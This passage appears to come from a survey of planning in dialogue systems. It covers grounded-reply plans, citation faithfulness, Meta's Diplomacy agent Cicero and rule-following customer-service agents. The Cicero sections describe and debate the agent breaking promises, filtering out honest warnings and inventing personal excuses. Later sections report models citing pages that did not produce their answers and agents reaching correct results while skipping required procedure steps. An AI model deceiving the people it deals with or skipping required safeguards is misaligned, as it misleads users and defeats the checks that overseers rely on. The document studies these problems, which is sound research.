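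The researchers use "attribution" for how well the source supports a reply and "specificity" for how well the reply fits the conversation. They estimated attribution with a neural network that judges whether one text follows from another, and specificity with the probability that the chat model DialoGPT assigned to the reply as the next message. Both scores are easy to inflate. Removing words from the conversation before the model generated a reply raised attribution and lowered specificity, and removing words from the source had the opposite effect.

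They rescaled both scores so that copying the source gets 1 for attribution and 0 for specificity, and DialoGPT's own reply, written without the source, gets the reverse. With $A$ for attribution and $S$ for specificity, the combined score is the harmonic mean

$$H = \frac{2AS}{A+S}$$

Either extreme therefore scores 0 overall.

The study used Wizard of Wikipedia and gave every system the source sentence that the human had marked. T5, a standard language model, wrote a plan and then a reply. Plans took one of three forms: a list of keywords, such as "denmark edge sweden norway germany"; a set of eight features, including the dialogue act, the emotion, whether to use the first person and how closely to follow the source; or both. The researchers also trained an editor to make plans resemble those behind high-scoring replies, and ran it up to nine times on each plan.

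For the human scores, three people rated each system's replies to 100 examples. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, but the automatic scores are not comparable with the human ones.

| System | Automatic attribution | Automatic specificity | Automatic combined | Human attribution | Human specificity | Human combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, no content plan | 0.639 | 0.385 | 0.481 | 0.880 | 0.761 | 0.816 |
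| T5, told to stay close to source | 0.862 | 0.297 | 0.442 | 0.907 | 0.718 | 0.802 |
| Dodeca, an older chat model | 0.656 | 0.338 | 0.446 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.809 |
| Keywords | 0.595 | 0.368 | 0.455 | 0.873 | 0.777 | 0.822 |
| Keywords, edited | 0.660 | 0.376 | 0.479 | 0.867 | 0.762 | 0.811 |
| Features | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.787 |
| Features, edited | 0.802 | 0.353 | 0.490 | 0.870 | 0.719 | 0.787 |
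| Both | 0.520 | 0.406 | 0.456 | 0.837 | 0.752 | 0.792 |
| Both, edited | 0.648 | 0.382 | 0.481 | 0.813 | 0.742 | 0.776 |

Planning without editing lowered T5's automatic score. Editing brought the planned systems back to plain T5's level, with edited features slightly ahead. Human raters, however, scored edited features well below plain T5. They rated unedited keywords highest, though that version had the lowest automatic score of the six planned versions. Editing raised the automatic score for every form of plan but never raised the combined human score.

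Even the keyword plan's lead over T5, 0.006, is too small to count as an improvement, because the standard errors for its human scores are about 0.02. A second table in the paper lists the keyword system's specificity as 0.770, which would shrink its lead to about 0.002.

Editing went wrong in the iguana conversation. Under the original plan, the system replied that it wasn't sure, but that it did know iguanas "can range in length including their tail". The editor switched the plan from personal to objective and increased the required agreement with the source, and the reply became "yes they can range in length including their tail". This followed the new plan, but it seems to answer a question about teeth with a statement about length. DialoGPT tends to favour short, bland replies like this one, so the edits may have exploited a weakness of the specificity score. The human replies also received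 an automatic score of only 0.231, below every model in the table, perhaps because people use richer sentences and add their own opinions.

In early experiments by Chawla and colleagues, the model relied too heavily on its plan and ignored the source and the conversation, which hurt its replies when the plan was poor. To counter this problem, the reverse of bypass, they dropped and shuffled parts of the plans during training.

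The study is the clearest evidence so far that a readable, editable plan doesn't necessarily improve the reply. However, it covers only one small model writing replies of a sentence or two, and without an oracle-plan test, it leaves open whether better plans would have helped. The result doesn't contradict K2R's, because K2R's plan selected the knowledge, while in this study even the T5 baseline was given the right sentence. Most of the benefit may come from choosing which knowledge to use, and planning how to use it may add little.

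### Whether answers follow their cited sources

Current assistants that search the web still choose sources before they answer, and they usually show them as citations. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT return citations to developers as separate fields, while Google's Gemini embeds them in the text, and software has to extract them. These citations are web addresses, without the query that found the page or the passage the model used, both of which BlenderBot 3 displayed. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) states that the steps of choosing sources, writing the answer and displaying citations are often hidden inside the platform.

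A reply can also link a statement to a page that does not support it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which up to 90% of medical answers from language models were not fully supported by their sources. That figure is the upper end of the range in one demanding field, and it includes answers that were only partly unsupported.

Bad sources remain a problem. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found AI-generated pages among the citations of four popular generative search engines, in answers on politics, health and the environment. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites an audit of four engines by Allaham and Diakopoulos that found the share was about 16%. A page written by AI may be accurate, but an answer that follows it closely will repeat any mistakes in it.

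*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from memory and then add a citation that happens to fit, so even a page that fully supports an answer may not have produced it. Written reasoning has the same faithfulness problem. A developer can test for this by changing the passage and running the model again, as Adolphs and colleagues did with the huskies. Suppose the Elmford museum changes its Sunday opening time from 10 to 11 and updates its website. An assistant that takes the time from the page will say 11, while one that answers from memory may still say 10 and cite the updated page.

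## Cicero, whose messages follow planned moves

A knowledge sentence shows a developer what a reply was based on, but she has to check elsewhere whether it is true. Plans are easier to check in the board game Diplomacy, where a plan can be a list of moves. Players move minutes after sending their messages, so anyone with the logs can compare the plan, the message and the action. Meta's program Cicero uses such plans to play Diplomacy and negotiates with people in ordinary English. Researchers still disagree about whether it deceives the people it plays with.

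Diplomacy has seven players, each representing a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres with armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who are free to break any promises they make. Everyone then submits orders at the same time. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Units with equal support block each other, so a player without allies usually makes little progress.

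### From the board to a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which has a planner that chooses moves and a generator that writes messages about them. For each message, Cicero predicts everyone's moves, plans its own, forms an intent, writes candidate messages and filters them.

The prediction starts with a model that imitates human players, using the board and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each player's possible moves. On its own, such a model is easy to fool. In an example from the paper's supplement, the model was playing England and gave a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium 85%. People usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model had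 learned to treat thanks as evidence of an agreement.

A planning algorithm called piKL corrects these predictions. It assumes that each player $i$ wants a good score but also tends to play as people usually do, and it looks for the move probabilities $\pi_i$ that maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

$u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' move probabilities, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation model's prediction. The last term penalizes $\pi_i$ for departing from that prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A false message of thanks can change $\tau_i$, but it doesn't improve a bad move's score, so the planner can still reject the move.

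Cicero then chooses its own moves $a$ by maximising $u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)$, with $\lambda = 0.003$. The second term favours moves that fit the conversation, including Cicero's promises, but its effect is small. Suppose Cicero has promised to support England, and the imitation model gives support 100 times the probability of an attack. Cicero still attacks if doing so raises its expected share of the points by more than 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, which is roughly a tenth of the average player's share of 1/7.

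The intent combines Cicero's planned moves with a set of moves for the recipient. Cicero picks the set that would help it most from those the recipient might plausibly make. The intent also includes a short forecast of both players' later moves, which comes from an imitation model instead of the planner.

The generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, takes the intent, the board and all of Cicero's conversations as input. In an example from Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), Cicero plays France and plans to enter Burgundy with English support. Its message might be, "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" Changing the intent changes the message. Bakhtin and colleagues gave Cicero three different intents in the same position, with Cicero playing England. It asked France for support when the plan was to take Belgium with French help, and offered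 support when the plan was to help France take Belgium.

In the notation of the first section, Cicero learns $p(y \mid x, z)$ from people but gets $z$ from its planner, so it can propose better moves than the people it imitates. It replans every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan at the end of the turn.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. The researchers did not tell the other players that they were facing a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game.

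### Intents for 12.9 million human messages

To train the generator, the researchers needed messages paired with intents, but players don't write down their intents. They had 12,901,662 messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy, along with the moves that the players eventually made. Those moves would have been poor labels for intent. If a player promised support and then attacked, the generator would learn to promise support when the planned move was an attack. If a player changed plans later in the turn, the label would have little to do with the message.

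Bakhtin and colleagues instead defined the intent of a message as the moves that its sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. They trained a separate intent model to predict those moves, using only turns that seemed truthful. To find the untruthful ones, they calculated how likely someone was to write a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. They removed the 5% of turns for which this was most likely.

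To label a message, the researchers gave the intent model the conversation only up to that point and added an invented exchange in which both players wrote, "I've entered those orders." This made a tentative proposal look like an agreement, so the model predicted the proposed moves.

The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages they had matched with moves by hand. For example, they matched "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A simple version of the intent model predicted the right orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and removing suspected lies raised it to 97%. A prediction counted as correct if it contained the right orders, whatever else it contained, so the labels may be less exact than the 97% suggests.

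The researchers removed suspected lies only from the intent model's training data. The generator still trained on dishonest messages, but the intent model normally labeled a false promise of support with a support move. The generator could therefore learn how to word a promise from these messages without learning to pair it with an attack.

### What the intents added to the messages

To measure the effect of the intents, Bakhtin and colleagues compared three generators in 126 game situations. The first read only the conversation, the second also read the state of the game, and the third, Cicero's own, also read the intent. Two expert players judged each unfiltered message. Lower perplexity is better.

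| Generator | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| With game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| With game state and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

The middle generator was not given the plan, yet 105 of its 126 messages were consistent with it. Some messages probably fit almost any plan, and for others the sensible move may have been obvious from the board. Adding the intents still cut the number of inconsistent messages from 21 to 9.

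The intents also increased the number of high-quality messages from 37 to 47, but that difference could be due to chance. The experts were two of the paper's authors, although they didn't know which generator had written each message. They had also picked the 126 situations because they found them interesting, so the percentages may not apply to routine turns.

This test measured messages, not game results, and in simulated games the intents did not help. Against six bots that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% with intents and 35.5% without them. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without intents scored 14.5%, close to the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally good. The version without intents also ran without filters, so it sent more messages, and sending more messages raised scores against the imitation bots regardless of content. When the researchers made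 the full Cicero send about four times as many messages, its score against those bots rose to 50.4%. They concluded that such games may be a poor way to evaluate dialogue, so the effect of the intents on games with people remains unknown.

### What the filters let through

Cicero checks each candidate message because its generator sometimes contradicts the intents it is given. A prediction model estimates how likely Cicero's planned moves are before the message and how likely they would be after it. A filter removes the message if it makes those moves clearly less likely. For example, if Cicero plans to leave the English Channel, the filter should remove a message that says Cicero will stay.

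The researchers calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from five games with people, in which annotators had found 20 mismatches. The filter caught 13 of the mismatches (65%) but also removed about 238 of the other messages (24%), so only about one in 19 removed messages was a known mismatch. Filtering reduced the share of mismatches from 2% to about 0.9%. The 65% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 mismatches, and it may be too high because the researchers also set the filter's threshold on these messages.

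A Diplomacy expert reviewed the filter's decisions in five further games and found that most of the removed messages did not clearly contradict the plan. Removing them may have done little harm, though, because the expert also found that many were bad or "generic waffle".

Cicero also uses a set of 16 classifiers to detect nonsense, which discarded 53% of the messages it checked in the league. Another filter estimates how the recipient would react to each of eight candidate messages. If the differences are large enough, it removes the three that would leave Cicero worst off. This can remove a message that warns a player of an attack, for example.

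Some errors still got through the filters. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Meta published this exchange as an example of the filters' limits. Even a perfect mismatch filter might not have prevented the contradiction, because the plan can change between messages, so two messages can contradict each other even if each matched the plan when it was sent.

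### A plan that contains only moves

Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, which could have specified which moves to focus on, which other players' moves to discuss or what tone to use. They decided against this because richer intents are harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. They are also more likely to contain combinations unlike anything in the generator's training data, which would make its output less reliable.

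Plain moves sometimes caused that last problem as well. Because people rarely announce an attack beforehand, the training data contained few honest messages with hostile intents. The generator therefore had few examples to learn from for the times when Cicero planned an attack.

The generator has to supply whatever the plan leaves out, as with coarse dialogue acts in price negotiation. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control when Cicero asked questions, revealed information or explained its moves. Cicero also planned its messages around the current turn only and did not account for how they might affect relationships later in the game.

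One of Cicero's messages shows the effect of these gaps. After a ten-minute technical failure, another player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. No list of moves could have led to that reply, but the generator had learned from people who chat about their lives during games. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to limit such made-up details.

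In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. This could be true, since the planner predicts other players' moves. But the intent contains planned moves and not the reasons for them, so the generator probably wrote the explanation without any information about why the planner chose the attack. The explanation may be just a typical human excuse.

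### How far the score depended on the messages

Cicero's conversations affected its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave in the league with those it would have given before anyone spoke. Conversation raised the average number of supported moves that Cicero successfully coordinated with another player from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players in those games averaged 3.5.

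*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's messages helped it win. In each of 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could communicate and four were silent. In some games, the three could write freely. In others, only messages about game actions went through, or the system replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

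The content of the messages made little difference. Sending only messages about game actions, the best alternative to random messages, gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

Cicero also played 24 games with people and won 20. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so its 20 wins were clearly more than the 14 or so expected if all players had been equally good. On average, it finished with more supply centres than people did whichever country it played, although the gap was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

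*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents software that lets any language model play the full game, cites Wongkamjan and colleagues' study as evidence that Cicero won mainly through strategy. Cicero's strategy was strong, and *DipLLM* (2025) still treated it as the state of the art in games without messages. But the 180 games had no human players, and a copy of Cicero has a planner that limits how much any message can influence it. People may refuse to cooperate with a player who says nothing or writes nonsense. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to test a Cicero with restricted messages against people but had not yet done so.

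Communication does seem to matter when people play Diplomacy. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found strong correlations between how people negotiate and their success in the game. This doesn't prove that the talk caused the success, since good negotiators may also be good tacticians.

### Lying and persuading

In the 24 games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how often players broke promises and changed each other's minds. A program turned each message into a structured description of the moves it mentioned. A promise counted as broken if the sender's final orders did not include the promised move. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that they had not originally planned.

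To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what each player had planned before talking. They asked people to enter their planned moves at the start of each turn, but for Cicero they could use the stored intents.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises | Success of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
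| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The result for deception depends on counting per message, and Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages per player as people did. Each Cicero broke about 1.3 promises per game, almost as many as each person, who broke about 1.4.

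The counts are also unreliable. Experts checked a sample of about 4,800 messages and found that only 51% of the promises the program marked as broken were broken, and that it had missed 29% of the broken promises. The program looked only for promises about particular moves, but people often lie about alliances instead. Human players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to each other (about 2%) as lies.

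Distrust may partly explain Cicero's low success at persuasion. Unlike the league players, these players knew that programs were taking part, and they became good at spotting them. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero, compared with 7.1% of those from people. But their suspicions were unreliable. They correctly identified only five lies in the messages that people sent each other.

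Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, called what Cicero says over a game "garbage" in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) and said that it did not reflect what Cicero was doing. The low rate of broken promises doesn't support his second claim for messages about specific moves, but that rate doesn't cover general talk about alliances and goodwill. Human players agreed that the programs communicated transparently in 17% of the 42 survey responses, and that people did in 45%.

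### The charge of deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero's planner had kept its dialogue "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reject this description in *AI Deception*. Based on transcripts of Cicero's games, they accuse it of breaking agreements, lying and planning deception in advance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the claim that Cicero planned fake alliances.

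Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Then it promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

The order of events rules out a single change of plan, but Cicero could have changed its plan twice. It replans after every message, so it could have planned an attack when it talked to Germany, switched to cooperation when it talked to England, and later switched back. In the fast league games, a separate computer handled the conversation with each player, and a message to one player could be slightly out of date with respect to the others. Cicero could therefore tell two players different things without having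 planned to fool either.

Cicero could also have written the promise while its plan was still to attack. An intent lists only moves, so it can't include a promise about what Cicero would do if someone invaded. The generator's input also includes Cicero's conversations with every player, so it contained the plot with Germany when Cicero wrote to England. In the training data, people who had just arranged an attack had often reassured their victim. If the generator followed that pattern instead of the intent, it produced a lie that the planner had not chosen, and the filter failed to catch it.

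The intent stored with the message to England could show which explanation is right. If it contained peaceful moves, the promise was consistent with the plan at that moment. If it contained the attack, the generator either departed from the plan or produced a misleading message that didn't contradict it. Park and colleagues base their case on the messages, which are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

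Cicero could still mislead people even if every message matched its intent. Its value filter removes the candidate messages that would lead the recipient to make the worst moves for Cicero. When Cicero plans an attack, this can remove honest warnings and leave friendly or vague messages. The researchers built the filter to keep Cicero from leaking its plans, but because it selects messages by their effect on the recipient, it comes closer to deliberate concealment than any other part of the design.

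Cicero also has no reliable way to withdraw a promise. The component that decides when to send a message takes the conversation and the board as input but not the intent, so a switch from supporting England to attacking it doesn't in itself prompt a message to England. If Cicero does write again, the value filter may remove a message that reveals the new plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues count such silent changes of plan as deception, even without an intention to deceive, because the other player continues to rely on the promise.

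Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of its effect on other players, while accepting that its designers aimed for honesty. By these definitions, the charge is plausible, since Cicero repeatedly broke agreements and gained from it. Calling the deception "premeditated" is a stronger claim, because it implies that Cicero planned to create a false belief, and no part of an intent can represent a belief. The researchers' defence is also narrower than it sounds, because a message that honestly reports the current plan is of little use to a player who needs the promise to last until the end of the turn.

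Developers could make such promises more dependable. Raising $\lambda$ would make Cicero follow the conversation more closely, but only as closely as people do, and people break promises too. Developers could more directly store each promised move and block any final orders that omit it, or at least have Cicero send a correction when the plan changes. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) presents Diplomacy programs that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts through a formal protocol, which works because both sides use a fixed language. A version of Cicero would first have to recognise promises in free conversation, and the detector in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study was wrong about half of the broken promises it reported.

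## Customer-service assistants with developer-written flows

Cicero replans after every message, so it can abandon a move it has promised. A program that transfers bank customers' money needs to be more predictable. It should check the balance and ask for confirmation before every transfer, whatever the customer writes. One way to do this is to use a language model to interpret the customer's words and ordinary code to choose every next step. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) describe such a system in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*. They work for Rasa, which sells it.

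For each task, the developer writes a flow, which is a list of steps with any branches between them. The flow for a money transfer collects the recipient and the amount, checks that the account holds enough, asks the customer to confirm and makes the transfer. If the account holds too little, the flow asks for the amount again. The developer also writes each question, but nothing about how customers might answer.

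The language model reads the conversation, the flows and the current state of the task. It then usually writes one to three commands from a fixed list.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| StartFlow | Begins a task |
| CancelFlow | Abandons the current task |
| SetSlot | Records a value, such as an amount |
| Clarify | Asks which of several tasks the customer means |
| ChitChat | Responds to small talk |
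| KnowledgeAnswer | Looks up a general question in the company's documents |
| HumanHandoff | Passes the conversation to a member of staff |

Because the model reads the whole conversation, it can interpret indirect answers. If the assistant asks whether a traveller is flying economy and she answers "sadly", the model should write SetSlot(economy_class, true).

Let $s$ be the stored state, meaning the active flows and the values collected so far, and let $c$ be the commands. Then

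$$c \sim p(c \mid x, s), \qquad (s', a) = f(s, c)$$

The language model supplies $p$. The function $f$ is ordinary code that updates the state to $s'$ and selects the next step $a$. Each step that speaks to the customer has a prewritten sentence, so the reply always follows the plan and nothing bypasses it. Optionally, a language model can reword the sentence to suit the conversation. This allows bypass again, and Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not keep the original meaning.

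### Changing the amount midway

In one of Rasa's test conversations, a customer sends money to John and changes the amount just before confirming. The table adds the commands that the model would need to write.

| What the customer does | Command | What the code does next |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to transfer money | StartFlow(transfer_money) | Asks for the recipient |
| Names John | SetSlot(recipient, John) | Asks for the amount |
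| Says $100 | SetSlot(amount, 100) | Asks the customer to confirm $100 to John |
| Says she meant $110 | SetSlot(amount, 110) | Reports the change and asks her to confirm $110 |
| Agrees | SetSlot(confirmation, true) | Makes the transfer |

The transfer flow has no step for corrections because Rasa supplies general procedures for corrections, cancellations and interruptions that work with every flow. If the customer had asked for her balance midway, the system would have put the balance flow on top of the transfer flow, finished the balance flow and returned to the transfer.

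Suppose the customer complains that the bank sent $100. If the log has no command setting the amount to 110, the model misread the customer's message, and the developer can rewrite the slot's description or try another model. If the command is there but the second confirmation is missing, the code that handles corrections is at fault. The developer can also check whether the system repeated the balance check for the new amount, since an account with $105 in it would pass for $100 but not for $110. None of these repairs requires labelled conversations or retraining.

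The model can't delete or reorder the steps of a flow, so Bocklisch and colleagues argue that a malicious customer can't override the bank's procedure. The model can still write a permitted command with the wrong value, such as the wrong recipient. The confirmation step is the customer's best protection against that error.

In the Rasa researchers' tests, an assistant built on their new design passed 68 of 71 conversations. One built on Rasa's older design, which sorts each message into one of a fixed set of intents, passed 34. The new assistant also took fewer lines of code and data (1,169 against 1,713). However, the researchers used the tests to guide how they built both assistants, and the tests varied what customers did more than how they phrased it. They advise against relying too heavily on the figures. *ADL* (2025), a paper from outside Rasa that presents another language for building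 chatbots, compares a Rasa retail-banking bot with its own version. It credits Rasa with stable text comprehension and strict adherence to predefined logic. Neither comparison shows how flows perform against a language model that reads the bank's rules and acts on its own.

### Flows computed by a planner

Hand-written flows get harder to manage as the number of possible paths grows. In *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) had a program compute the paths instead. The designer lists the actions available to the assistant without putting them in order. An action can send a message, call an outside service or apply a logical rule. For each action, the designer specifies what must be true beforehand, the possible outcomes and what each outcome changes. If the assistant asks for a destination, for example, the customer might name a valid place,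 say they no longer want to travel or give an answer the system can't understand. The designer also marks the outcomes that complete the task.

An automated planner (a general program that searches for ways to reach a goal) then works out what to do after every outcome. It produces a graph in which each node is an action and each edge is an outcome. The planner records only whether the destination is known, and a separate program stores the city, so the graph doesn't need a branch for every city.

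In one example, an assistant helps a mechanic inspect a car. Each extra car part adds one action and one variable to the designer's description but roughly doubles the size of the graph. With one, two, three and four parts, the graph had 7, 15, 31 and 63 nodes, or $2^{n+2}-1$ for $n$ parts. If the pattern continued, ten parts would require 13 actions and produce 4,095 nodes. The planner took 0.023 seconds for four parts.

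These figures probably overstate the work saved. The planner writes out each combination of inspected and uninspected parts separately, while a developer could write a short loop that asks about the next uninspected part. The planner should save more work when the steps depend on one another in irregular ways. An assistant that recommended one of three credit cards needed 17 actions, and its graph had 482 nodes and 1,857 edges.

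A graph of that size is hard to read in full, so Muise and colleagues built a tool for exploring it. The designer can expand one branch at a time, chat with the assistant while the tool marks its path, or replay a past conversation step by step. Pointing at a message highlights the matching part of the graph.

In an example from *Generating Dialogue Agents via Automated Planning* (Botea, Muise and colleagues, 2019), an assistant asks whether a traveller wants to check in luggage. The traveller can decline, ask for two suitcases, say yes without giving a number or say something irrelevant. After an irrelevant answer, the assistant asks again, and in the simplified graph it can do so forever. The planner accepts such loops because it assumes that every outcome will eventually occur. But people may keep giving the same useless answer, so the designer has to add a limit on repeats.

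The designer repairs a computed flow by changing an action and rerunning the planner. Botea and colleagues consider this a key advantage, because correcting many hand-written plans one by one is tedious and error-prone. But one change can also alter paths the designer didn't mean to touch, so she has to inspect the graph again. IBM integrated the method into a human-resources product. The published evaluation by Muise and colleagues measures graph size and software speed, but not how well customers were served.

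### Agents that read the rules

A company can avoid both kinds of flow by giving a language model its rules as text and software tools for looking up and changing accounts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in an online shop and at an airline. A second language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The agent must obey the company's rules while it talks to the customer and uses the tools. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information she needed.

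A company also needs the agent to succeed consistently. The researchers therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. For a task with three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, and pass^4 is zero.

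GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, had a pass^1 of 61% in the shop and 35% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others rarely.

The researchers examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55%, it entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it took the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. One rule allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and then couldn't exchange the second. A flow could prevent this by having the agent ask about other items before making the exchange. It would help less when an agent picks the wrong lamp from a long list.

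*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support, where customers have to do some of the work themselves, such as turning off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Models scored about 20 points higher when they could operate the customer's phone themselves, so guiding another person was a large part of the difficulty. The simulated customers also made mistakes, so some apparent failures may not be the agent's fault. Their error rate was 16% in telephone support and 40% in the original shop test, and their critical error rates were 6% and 12%, respectively.

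### Guided and free agents on the same tasks

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, gave agents the same procedures in two ways. One agent received a whole procedure as a long set of if-then instructions. The other received one step at a time, and ordinary code chose the next step based on the results of each tool call. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs the step-by-step design for its clients' call centres, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

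In 703 simulated conversations about shopping, loans and telephone services, GPT-4o scored 0.564 when given the full instructions and 0.717 when given one step at a time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 with one step at a time, which was higher than GPT-4o with the full instructions. When the customer supplied every detail and the tools worked, GPT-4o's scores were almost identical (0.871 with the full instructions and 0.873 with one step at a time). The difference came from conversations in which a tool failed (0.511 and 0.857) or the customer left out a detail (0.309 and 0.530). In those conversations, the agent with the full instructions often continued despite the problem, while the step-by-step agent stopped.

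The scoring favours the step-by-step agent because one missing, extra or misordered tool call reduces a conversation's score to zero. A free agent that made a harmless extra lookup would therefore score zero. All the models in the study were also at least a year old when it appeared.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested newer models on the τ²-bench tasks. GPT-5.4 first turned each company's rules into a graph of steps. Whenever the customer writes, a separate verifier model finds the first unfinished step in the graph and sends the agent instructions. The agent still chooses its own words and actions. After each customer message, the software blocks the agent's first unauthorised change to an account, but if the agent ignored the instructions and tried again, the change would go through.

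The table compares GPT-5.4 with and without this guide. The last column shows the share of each company's rules that require actions in a particular order.

| Company | Free, pass^1 | Guided, pass^1 | Free, pass^4 | Guided, pass^4 | Rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 77.5% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 4.7% |
| Shop | 80.0% | 80.9% | 59.6% | 61.4% | 3.6% |
| Telephone support | 38.4% | 86.6% | 19.3% | 61.4% | 54.0% |

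The guide made the biggest difference in telephone support, where an agent has to diagnose a fault, suggest a fix and check that it worked. The guide made no clear difference in the shop, where few rules depend on order.

However, the free agent's score in telephone support is surprisingly low. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored only four points higher than GPT-4.1 had in 2025 and lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the latest version of the benchmark corrects more than 75 shop and airline tasks but leaves the telephone tasks unchanged. The set-up may have held the free agent back, so a stronger free agent might need the guide much less. On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the free agent's pass^4 from 46% to 72%, a larger gain than adding the guide to GPT-5.4 produced. Adding the guide then raised Claude's score only to 78%.

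The benefit seems to depend on a separate component that tracks the agent's place in the procedure. On a smaller set of shop tasks, GPT-5.4's pass^4 fell from 57.5% to 35% when the researchers put the graph in its instructions and removed the verifier. With the verifier, it rose to 72.5%. On 40 telephone tasks, FlowAgent, an earlier design that puts the procedure in the agent's instructions and adds some software checks, reached 35%, compared with 67.5% for the guide.

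### Broken rules behind successful results

An agent can reach the correct final state of the database while breaking the rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that their test would count a return as successful even if the agent had never asked the customer to confirm it. Kang and colleagues measured how often agents broke the rules in telephone support. Two of them listed required steps, such as identifying the customer and diagnosing the fault before changing anything. The free agent reached the right result in 79 of 160 runs but followed every step in only 28 of those. The guided agent reached the right result in 142 runs and followed every step in 90. The guide helped considerably, but more than a third of the guided agent's successes still broke the procedure.

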